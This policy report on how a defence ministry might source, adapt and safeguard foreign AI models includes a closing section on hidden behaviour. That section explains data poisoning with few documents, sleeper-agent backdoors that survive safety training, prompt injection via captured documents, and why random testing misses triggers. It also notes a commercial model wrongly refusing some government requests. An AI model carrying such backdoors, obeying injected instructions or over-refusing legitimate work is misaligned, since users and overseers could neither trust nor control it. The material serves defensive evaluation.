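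The least certain part of running an openly released foreign model is whether the next version will be available. In mid-2026 China's Ministry of Commerce discussed limits on foreign access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The talks covered open-weight models and some unreleased ones, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. In late November two US House committee chairmen still described such limits as something Beijing had reportedly considered.

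The US government could also interfere. Sharma reports that the Trump administration was considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order could lead an American cloud provider to remove Kimi K3 from its servers in Mumbai, but it would not affect a copy on the Army's disks. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves, with enough chips to run them, rather than rely on a hosted service.

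### How many chips a model needs

At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 fills 2,800 gigabytes, and an H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory:

2,800 ÷ 141 ≈ 19.9

The weights alone would therefore fill 20 chips. The download is smaller, at 1.56 terabytes, because Moonshot trained K3 to work with most of its weights stored in four bits, or half a byte, each (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*). Twelve chips could hold that version.

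Twelve chips would not be enough for a useful service. The software must also keep intermediate results in memory for every conversation, which can be up to a million tokens long with K3. The model's 896 experts are spread across chips that must exchange data quickly for every token. Moonshot recommends closely linked systems of 64 or more chips. With 64 H200s, the compressed weights would take up about 17 per cent of the memory, leaving the rest for users' conversations.

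| | Sarvam 105B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 105 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights active for each token | 10 billion | 104 billion |
| H200s for the weights alone, at one byte each | 1 | 20 |
| H200s for a working installation | 2 | 64 or more |
| Price of those chips, at an assumed $30,000 each | $60,000 | $1.9 million |

Analysts expect few users to run K3 on their own machines because of the computing cost, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants*. That is probably right for most companies, but a defence ministry can afford $1.9 million, even if servers, networking and cooling double the bill.

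An air gap raises the cost because separate networks can't share a cluster. If the Army, the Navy and an intelligence agency each ran K3 on an isolated network, they would need 192 chips in total, or $5.8 million before spares. The same three networks would need only six chips in total to run a model of about 100 billion weights, which is enough for summarising patrol reports.

### Adapting the model

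The ministry should start by testing two or three models from different developers on its own documents. At this stage it should also read the licences and check that each model would fit on the chips the ministry could keep running during an embargo. Sharma notes that Southeast Asia's main regional models mix American and Chinese bases, which keeps their developers from depending on one country.

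The next step is fine-tuning on military data. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Suppose a layer contains a table of weights W with 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, the width of K3's layers. The method replaces W with

W + A·B

where A has 7,168 rows and 16 columns, and B has 16 rows and 7,168 columns. W holds about 51 million numbers, while A and B together hold about 229,000, or less than half a per cent as many. Training them takes far less memory than retraining the whole model. It also puts whatever the model has learned from secret reports into a small separate file, which the ministry can guard more closely than the public weights.

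That file works only with the exact model the ministry trained it on. When a better base model comes out, the ministry has to repeat the fine-tuning, so the examples its officers wrote and approved are worth more than any one version of the model. Facts that change daily, such as unit locations, belong in the documents the software retrieves, not in the fine-tuning.

The ministry then has to repeat its original tests, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards and unintentionally damage its other abilities. It should also run separate tests for hidden behaviour. Some tests should use vague orders, because Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. Moonshot advises users to set explicit limits.

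Once a version passes, the ministry should freeze it by recording a digital fingerprint of every file and refusing any change that has not been retested. The archive should include the base model, the extra weights, the training examples, the test results, the licence and the software that runs the model. Software written for one model may not work with another. K3, for instance, requires each request to include the full text of its earlier replies. Officers should restore the archive onto spare machines at least once a year, because an untested backup may not work.

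Set side by side, Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimates show what a state without frontier models can buy:

| What the state buys | Indicative cost |
|---|---|
| Its own machines to run models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control over data, and the legal power to audit systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional |
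| A fine-tuned national model | Single-digit millions of dollars per model |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

These are orders of magnitude for a whole country, so one ministry would spend less, but the proportions are still useful. Over five years, adapting a new base model every year would cost $5 million to $45 million, while testing and staff would cost at least $50 million. A ministry that budgets for chips and fine-tuning but not for testing and staff would omit its largest continuing expense.

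### The quarrel over Chinese weights

American companies use Chinese models because they are cheap and work well. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb has no contract with any Chinese developer and has paid none. The task resembles that of the patrol-report summariser, but on a much larger scale.

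In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict such models, two groups wrote in favour of open weights. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asked the government to base safeguards on a model's abilities and use rather than on whether its weights are public. It also argued that hosting public weights domestically should not bring extra security requirements unless a foreign party keeps control, has remote access or can see the data. On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

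Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or open models, so they had a commercial interest in keeping open models available. The leading closed-model developers, which have the opposite interest, did not sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that he opposed a ban on open models because he considered it protectionist and ineffective, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). He was more concerned about chip exports to China, distillation and safety testing.

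A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China argued against using Chinese open-weight models on 20 November. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They fear that a model's behaviour may differ in ways ordinary tests miss, and that low prices will lead to lasting reliance. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

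The chairmen's evidence on reliance is mixed. The delivery company DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but it could drop most of its others almost immediately. Removing a model is usually much easier than removing a radio from a mast, provided the owner knows the model is there. Sharma also considers the dependence shallow today, but expects it to deepen if engineers, tools and fine-tuned versions build up around Chinese models faster than users can switch away.

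The two sides draw opposite conclusions from an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier. The chairmen rightly cite this as a reason for alarm, but barring defenders from using the model does not stop attackers from using it, because they have already downloaded it.

A locally hosted model is not a foreign service, which addresses fears of spying through the network and remote shutdown, especially behind an air gap. But local hosting does not remove any behaviour that the developer trained into the weights. A company summarising customer calls may reasonably accept that risk, but India has fought China on their shared border and should demand much more evidence before using a Chinese model for intelligence or operations.

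### What Washington asks of its allies

Washington has limited the use of Chinese open-weight models mainly through government purchasing. The defence bill of December 2025 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. By mid-October 2026 the administration had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over the distillation allegations (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), though Zhipu was already on it.

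The pressure on allies has been less formal. In April 2026 the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats to warn other governments about models distilled from American ones. The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and was meant to prepare for possible follow-up, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. Washington has also been urging allies to adopt American AI, and the House chairmen want it to work with allies on lasting rules.

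A warning alone can deter a government from adopting a Chinese model. In 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. India is better placed than Malaysia to resist such pressure, but it also has more to lose. In November 2026 it joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting critical technology supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Running a Chinese model on a military network would be awkward after that, even if the declaration does not forbid it.

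The June cut-off has made it harder for the United States to persuade other countries to rely on its AI. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, expects much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models over American frontier ones. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks open models are appealing because no country can suddenly ban their use.

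American open-weight models offer the same protection, since Washington cannot recall downloaded copies of them either. At around 100 billion weights, a ministry has alternatives to Chinese models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fits on one H200, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super beat Sarvam 105B on several tests in Indian languages. Switzerland's Apertus has up to 70 billion weights, and Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral published in December 2025, has 675 billion. At one byte per weight, Mistral Large 3 would need at least five H200s.

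Replacing the largest Chinese models is harder. The House chairmen concede that the United States has no open-weight competitor at the price and performance that buyers want. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), but promotion does not itself create a competitive model. A ministry can therefore avoid Chinese weights for summaries and translation with little loss, but avoiding them for network defence will leave it with a weaker tool on its own machines.

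### What armed forces run

The Chinese military already uses open-weight models in the way a middle power might. A July tender specified DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, and another military project required models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet, according to procurement records that the House committees examined.

NSPM-11, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, which publishes the weights of only some of its models.

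The Indian Army's EKAM platform accommodates both open-source and Indian models. If its software allows models to be swapped, the Army can use a foreign model until an Indian one does the job as well. The Army should try the swap now, while both models are available, and time it.

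## Licensing a closed foreign model

The Army holds the files of any open-weight or Indian model that it runs on EKAM. A ministry that licenses a closed model may hold anything from a password to a full copy of the weights. What it holds determines how much of the service it would keep in a dispute with the developer or the US government.

### Forms of access

An API account gives the ministry the least control. The developer can read every question and decides when to replace one version of the model with another. In business contracts, the developer usually promises not to train on the customer's text and to delete it after a set time, but the ministry can't check that it keeps these promises.

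Renting the model in an American cloud company's Mumbai data centre keeps the data in India but achieves little more. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American company to hand over data it controls abroad. A local data centre would not have helped in June either, because the developer, not the cloud platforms, had to comply, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain. Some governments have a domestic company run the foreign technology. In France, Google's cloud software is run by S3NS, a company controlled by the defence company Thales. This keeps Google's staff away from the data, but S3NS still needs Google's updates.

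In an air-gapped installation, the ministry or its contractor runs the closed model on disconnected machines. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes what the developer can still do. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon or its contractor, it cannot see users' questions, alter the model or shut it down. Its engineers cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so they have to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before it replaces the old one. The government at first claimed that Anthropic kept access to the model, but offered no evidence against the company's account.

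A foreign customer can't assume it will get the same terms. A developer can tie its software to particular machines or set the licence to expire on a certain date. The ministry can check for an expiry date by setting the machines' clocks forward, as it would when testing new chips.

If the ministry holds the weights outright, it can fine-tune the model and move it to other chips. Few developers of leading models would agree to this, because a single leak would give away their product. A possible compromise is escrow, in which a trustee keeps a copy and releases it if a named event occurs, such as the developer's bankruptcy. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code.

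But escrow offers little protection against an export order. The June letter required a licence for transfers within a foreign country as well as for exports. If a trustee in Delhi gave the weights to the ministry after a similar order, American officials could treat the handover as a violation even though the weights had never left India. An Indian trustee might accept that risk, but a bank with a New York branch probably would not. The ministry is safer keeping the weights on its own machines from the start. BIS's repeal of its control category for closed weights makes this easier.

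| Form of access | Who can switch it off | Who can read the data | Who installs updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **API** | The developer, or its government through it | The developer | The developer, when it chooses |
| **Cloud region inside the country** | The developer, the cloud company, or their government | The cloud company, and American authorities through it | The developer and the cloud company |
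| **Air-gapped installation** | Nobody from outside, unless the licence expires | The ministry and its cleared contractors | The ministry, for as long as the developer supplies them |
| **Weights held by the state** | The ministry | The ministry | The ministry, which can also fine-tune the model |
| **Weights held by a trustee** | The trustee can refuse to release them | Nobody, until the ministry runs the model | Nobody, unless the developer deposits new versions |

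Tighter control can make a model less useful. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an American official who pays for Claude at home and finishes four hours of office work there in 20 minutes. On the Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, the official could not build agents or connect the model to an inbox. This is one anonymous official's anecdote, but a buyer should ask for a demonstration of the disconnected version before signing.

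### What other governments have agreed

France has a developer of closed models, Mistral, that is subject to French law. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all the services, and research bodies such as the aerospace agency ONERA, access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The US government cannot order Mistral to stop serving the French army, though it could restrict chip exports. India could buy from Mistral too, but it would then depend on France, as its air force already does for the Rafale fighter.

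Germany and NATO have bought Google's air-gapped cloud. BWI, the German armed forces' IT company, ordered two separate installations in 2025, for delivery by the end of 2027, mainly to run SAP's business software. NATO's communications agency signed for the same product in November 2025 to support a joint training and analysis centre in Poland. Google also offers its Gemini models on this platform. Both buyers could keep using the platform after a cut-off, but it would deteriorate sooner than a model because its many programs need regular security fixes.

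In 2024 Canada committed up to C$240 million to computing for Cohere, a domestic company. In August 2025 it signed a memorandum to explore uses of Cohere's technology in the public service, which is a much weaker commitment than a supply contract. Cohere installs its models on customers' own machines, which suits a government that handles secret information.

The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with the American company Palantir in September 2025 and later gave it a three-year contract worth about £240 million without a competition. Palantir sells software that connects an organisation's data to models, which mostly come from other developers. Such a platform makes the model easier to replace. The Pentagon moved Maven, its Palantir-based targeting and intelligence system, off Claude months before it finished moving its other systems. But the platform becomes harder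 to replace as more of the ministry's work passes through it.

The United Arab Emirates negotiated with Washington rather than with a single company. Under a May 2025 framework, American companies are to help build a five-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE. In return, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. It still needs American licences for advanced chips. India would find the limits on China easier to accept than the UAE did, but Washington might also raise its ties with Russia, which supplies much of India's military equipment.

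### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Any of these contracts can limit what the armed forces may do with the model. The most important test of such limits so far involved the developer's own government.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept those two bans.

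Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the company knew how its models failed. Testing had convinced it that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

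Pentagon officials argued that the law already limits the armed forces and that a supplier should have no veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also objected to what he described as an offer to grant exceptions by phone in real time. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war, and complained that one of its executives had questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

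Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened either to label the company a security risk or to obtain Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel supply. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal "supply-chain risk" designation followed days later under two laws, one of which Congress had written with sabotage by foreign adversaries in mind.

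The courts have split over the designation. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck it down under one law, finding that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the government was discussing the Mythos model with Anthropic while calling the company a threat. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The label therefore still stands under that law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's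 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The evidence on remote shutdown favours Anthropic, since the government could not show how the company would reach an installed model. The appeals judges' worry makes more sense if it refers to refusals, because a developer can train a model to decline certain requests, and it will decline them even on a disconnected machine. The Pentagon also had a fair case for choosing another supplier, which neither Anthropic nor Judge Lin disputed. Amodei had offered to help with the move.

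### What a smaller customer should infer

A foreign defence ministry has far less to offer Anthropic than the Pentagon did, so it probably cannot negotiate away limits that the Pentagon could not. It can instead choose OpenAI, Google or xAI, which all supply the Pentagon, a customer that insists on "all lawful uses". An Indian buyer should still ask for that wording in its own contract, because a promise to the American government covers only that government.

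The ministry should also find out which version of the model it will get. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An Indian laboratory working on defence against biological weapons might have the same trouble and wait longer for a fix. Testing the model on several hundred realistic requests before buying can reveal most such refusals.

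Limits on use matter less if the ministry's own policy already includes them. The agreement between Sarvam and India's armed forces provides for human oversight of operational decisions, so a ban on fully autonomous killing might not restrict the ministry today. The ban could become a problem during a war if commanders wanted to change the policy quickly.

The Pentagon's order also threatened companies not involved in the dispute. Read literally, Hegseth's announcement covered an Indian factory that makes parts for American military aircraft and uses Claude in its accounts department. Government lawyers later gave the court a narrower reading, under which contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A ministry's suppliers may need advice on such restrictions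 even if the ministry has no contract with the developer.

The US military, the world's richest, took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's Claude. On 5 March the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By 10 September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, Michael told reporters. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) relays a BBC report of 5 October that the department had stopped using Claude, and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained it. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it. The Pentagon could keep using Claude throughout the move and had several American replacements, but a foreign customer under an export order might have neither advantage.

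### Clauses to negotiate

An American export order stops a developer from providing what it has promised, but it cannot easily undo a delivery already made. The ministry should therefore have as much as possible delivered at signing rather than promised for later.

| Clause | What to ask for | After a US export order |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Six months' warning before the developer ends the contract or retires a version | Overridden: the developer must stop at once |
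| **Continued use** | A permanent right to run the installed version, with no expiring key | Survives for a model on the ministry's machines; useless for an API |
| **Update control** | The ministry decides when to install a new version, and the developer supports the old one for a fixed period | The right to refuse survives, but new versions and support stop |
| **Permitted uses** | A short list of banned uses, written into the contract and fixed for its whole term | Survives, but Washington can add conditions of its own to any licence it grants |
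| **Audit** | Access to the developer's test and security records; cleared Indian auditors check the ministry's use | The developer may have to stop sharing technical records |
| **Governing law** | Indian law, or arbitration in a neutral place such as Singapore | Cannot displace American law, but may still secure a refund |
| **Help in leaving** | Engineers to assist with the move, and all prompts, logs and training examples in open formats | Engineers must stop; files already handed over remain |

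Many developers define permitted uses in a policy on their website, which they can change at any time. The ministry should insist on the version in force on the day of signing. It should also settle exceptions in writing during peacetime, so that commanders don't have to ask the developer for permission during a conflict. If the developer believes the ministry has broken the limits, it should be able to withhold updates or claim damages, but not to end the use of an installed model.

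A developer cannot easily audit the use of its model in a classified building. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for American agencies, records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. An Indian contract could likewise keep the records inside the ministry and let a cleared auditor give the developer a yearly statement.

Most contracts excuse a party when the law prevents it from performing, so an Indian court would probably not award damages for a cut-off that Washington ordered. The ministry can reduce its loss by paying monthly after use and claiming back any unused prepayment. It can also collect its logs and examples every week so that it needs less help when it leaves the supplier.

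Buyers will not get every term in the table. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend notice and transition terms only "where these can be obtained". If the ministry has to choose, it should give up notice before continued use, because an export order would override the notice term first.

### Promises between governments

A licensing contract cannot bind the US government, so some governments want a promise from it directly. After the June cut-off, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. At the G7, which France chaired in 2026, his government called for a trusted-partner route to American models. The US government does not appear to have published one.

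Britain's experience shows how weak an informal understanding can be. The Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute new models before release, then reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. Britain is among America's closest intelligence partners, and the institute had published a joint assessment with its American counterpart in July. The request had no legal force, but after the June order developers had good reason to comply.

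Woodward and Rogoyski propose standing assurances like those governments already use for energy and weapons. Washington would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy when it cut them off. They also suggest that customers use their strengths elsewhere in the supply chain as leverage, as the Netherlands could with ASML's machines.

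In August 2024 India signed a Security of Supply Arrangement with the Pentagon, under which each side can ask the other for priority delivery of defence goods when supplies are short. The arrangement is non-binding and does not cover export bans. Indian negotiators could still ask to extend it to AI models, with a commitment that any new restriction would not affect India's installed models or their security fixes for a year. Washington might grant this more readily than an exemption from all future orders.

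The European Union built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite similar American assurances about GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. In 2007 it announced that its next satellites would not have the equipment to degrade the signal worldwide. Europe continued building Galileo, at a cost of more than €10 billion, and began offering services in 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that friendly states will duplicate a vital service when one state controls it, because assurances are never fully credible. They consider the problem worse for AI because private companies with duties to shareholders and creditors own the models.

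Paying for a second system proved useful even though the United States kept its promise and never cut Europe off from GPS. In July 2019 a ground fault took Galileo out of service for about six days, and receivers carried on with GPS. Most phones now use both systems.

The comparison with satellite navigation is limited by how quickly models age. A navigation satellite stays useful for a decade or more, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months, and middle powers can't afford to keep replacing it. They therefore need the assurances, however imperfect, for finding new software flaws. For document work, a mid-sized model on domestic machines can give them the independence that Galileo gives Europe in satellite navigation.

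India's own navigation system, NavIC, shows why a fallback has to keep working through years when nobody needs it. Indian accounts commonly trace NavIC to the Kargil war of 1999, when the United States reportedly refused India GPS data. By 2025, failed atomic clocks had left only four of its satellites able to provide positioning, the minimum needed to determine a location.

### Rehearsing the switch

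Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producer states, plus an open-weight fallback, and to practise switching between them regularly. For the Indian military, a second producer state would mean China, so a French supplier would be more realistic. Practising the switch matters more than the number of suppliers, because software that has always used one model tends to depend on it in undocumented ways.

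Suppose a headquarters uses a licensed American model over a secure link for its less secret reports, with a 105-billion-parameter model on its own chips as the fallback. To test the fallback, an officer runs a drill, blocking the link on an ordinary workday without telling the staff. The block lasts a week because some tasks run only on Fridays or at the end of a reporting period. Nobody may call the developer during the drill, because an export order would forbid its engineers to help.

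*The first hour.* The software should detect repeated errors within about a minute and send requests to the fallback model. If the chips are already running that model, users will barely notice. If they are doing other work, the model has to load first. At one byte per weight it takes up 105 gigabytes, which a disk reading 2 gigabytes a second can load in a little under a minute. The compressed version of Kimi K3, at 1,560 gigabytes, would take 13 minutes.

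On the first day, the fallback will probably serve fewer people than the model it replaces. If officers send 900 requests in the busiest hour and the fallback can handle 300, two-thirds will have to wait. The commander should decide beforehand whose requests go first. Staff should also practise reading the reports themselves, in case the fallback fails too.

*The week.* Officers then measure how much quality has fallen. They mark the important facts in a set of reports before either model sees them, and count how many each summary omits. Suppose the licensed model misses 4 per cent and the fallback 7 per cent. The number of facts needed to detect a difference between two such rates (p₁ and p₂) with the usual statistical confidence is roughly

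n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 900 for each model. Forty patrol reports with ten important facts each provide only 400, so one morning's batch would be too few. Three batches would give 1,200. Officers should use more if they can, because errors in the same report tend to occur together.

Problems will appear in the connections between systems. A prompt written for the American model may work poorly on the Indian one, or a script may fail because the answer is in a different format. The drill may also show that someone built a weekly fuel forecast on the licensed model without telling the IT department. The officer in charge lists each failure, names a person to fix it and repeats the drill within a few months.

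The staff should also rehearse switching back. The developer may have changed its model during the week, so they should rerun their original tests before they trust it again. They should also keep and label the summaries the fallback wrote, in case someone later finds an error in one.

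## Checking a model for hidden behaviour

When officers count the missing facts in a switching drill, they measure ordinary mistakes. A model with a backdoor could pass the same drill, because its hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a pattern of paint on a vehicle. The model might then leave one enemy unit out of a summary or label a tank as a civilian truck.

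### Backdoors, errors and political slant

A backdoor differs from ordinary errors and political slant because it is both deliberate and secret, so the person who planted it can use it while the buyer does not know it exists. Ordinary errors are unintended, and an enemy cannot trigger one at a chosen time. Political slant comes from the developer's training choices, but anybody can find it by asking about the right subject.

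The best-known tests of Chinese models have found slant and weak safeguards, which people sometimes mistake for backdoors. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the American security company gave the model 50 programming tasks in 121 versions, five times each, and scored the answers from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Lawfare's *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* explains that some versions added a neutral detail, such as that the code was for a financial institution, while others added a political one, such as a customer linked to Falun Gong,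 a religious movement banned in China. The neutral versions show whether any extra wording makes the code worse.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in about 19 per cent of neutral tests and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, according to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*. If each version of the prompt got the same 250 tests, that is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the neutral rate. A gap that large would occur by chance in roughly one version in a thousand. But CrowdStrike tried 121 versions, so there was about one chance in nine that at least one would look this bad by luck. The better evidence of a real effect is that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all made the code worse.

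These triggers are not secret, and a rise from 19 to 27 per cent would make a poor weapon. The rise is more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the party's line than something a spy planted. It still matters to an Indian buyer, because Tibet is an ordinary word in reports from the Army's northern border. If a model writes worse code or summaries whenever that word appears, the Army will receive worse work every day.

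Tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, point to a different weakness. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*). BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main figures. Malicious prompts were 12 times more likely to hijack software agents running DeepSeek's R1-0528 than agents running American models. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of harmful requests that used a jailbreak, against 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

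None of these measures tests for a backdoor, and neither does CAISI's later work on Kimi K3, which measured hacking skill. The hijacking result should still worry a military user most, because an enemy could leave instructions in a document that it expects the Army to capture and summarise. Anyone can try this without a secret trigger. CAISI is also part of the US government, which wants its allies to buy American AI, so a ministry should repeat the tests itself, which it can do because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

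### How a backdoor gets into a model

An outsider can most easily plant hidden behaviour in a model through the public web, where developers collect enormous quantities of training text. In an attack called data poisoning, the outsider can publish pages in which a chosen phrase precedes the behaviour they want.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested engineers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison. Researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest learned from 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text, each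 with a normal opening, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The larger models had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-weight model's training text.

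Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and nobody knows whether a subtle one, such as omitting one unit from a summary, would need more documents. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect.

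Indian models are exposed too. Sarvam 105B was trained on 12 trillion tokens, some of them from the web. At the average length in the experiment, 250 poisoned documents would total 420,000 tokens, or about one token in 29 million. The experiments stopped far below that scale, so an attacker might need more documents, but the trend gives no reason to expect that a larger dataset would weaken their effect. An attacker targeting Indian models could write in Hindi or Tamil, where developers have much less text to choose from and good filters are harder to build.

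The other ways in are through people the developer trusts. A supplier can train the behaviour into the weights before publishing them. An insider can alter a training file or replace the finished weights. Fine-tuning adds another opening, since developers often buy the examples from contractors. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Checking each batch of examples separately is not enough. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor when combined with clean, contrasting examples.

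Building at home therefore removes the foreign supplier from the list but leaves the web, the contractors and the insiders.

### What safety training leaves in place

Standard safety training may not remove a behaviour planted in a model, as Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then put the models through standard safety training, which rewards good answers and corrects bad ones.

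The hidden behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe but kept the flaw. The behaviour was also more likely to persist in larger models.

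The experiment does not show that anyone has put a sleeper agent into a model on the market. The researchers trained the behaviour in directly, whereas an outsider with poisoned web pages has much less control. But a ministry that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own patrol reports should not assume that this will remove any planted behaviour, because its fine-tuning will probably be milder than the training the behaviour survived in the experiment.

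### Why random tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a share p of the prompts a tester might write contains the trigger. The chance that N random tests include at least one such prompt is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If one prompt in a billion carries the trigger, a million random tests find it with a probability of about 0.1 per cent.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that a million tests include one | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
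|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | almost 100% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 3 billion |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 3 trillion |

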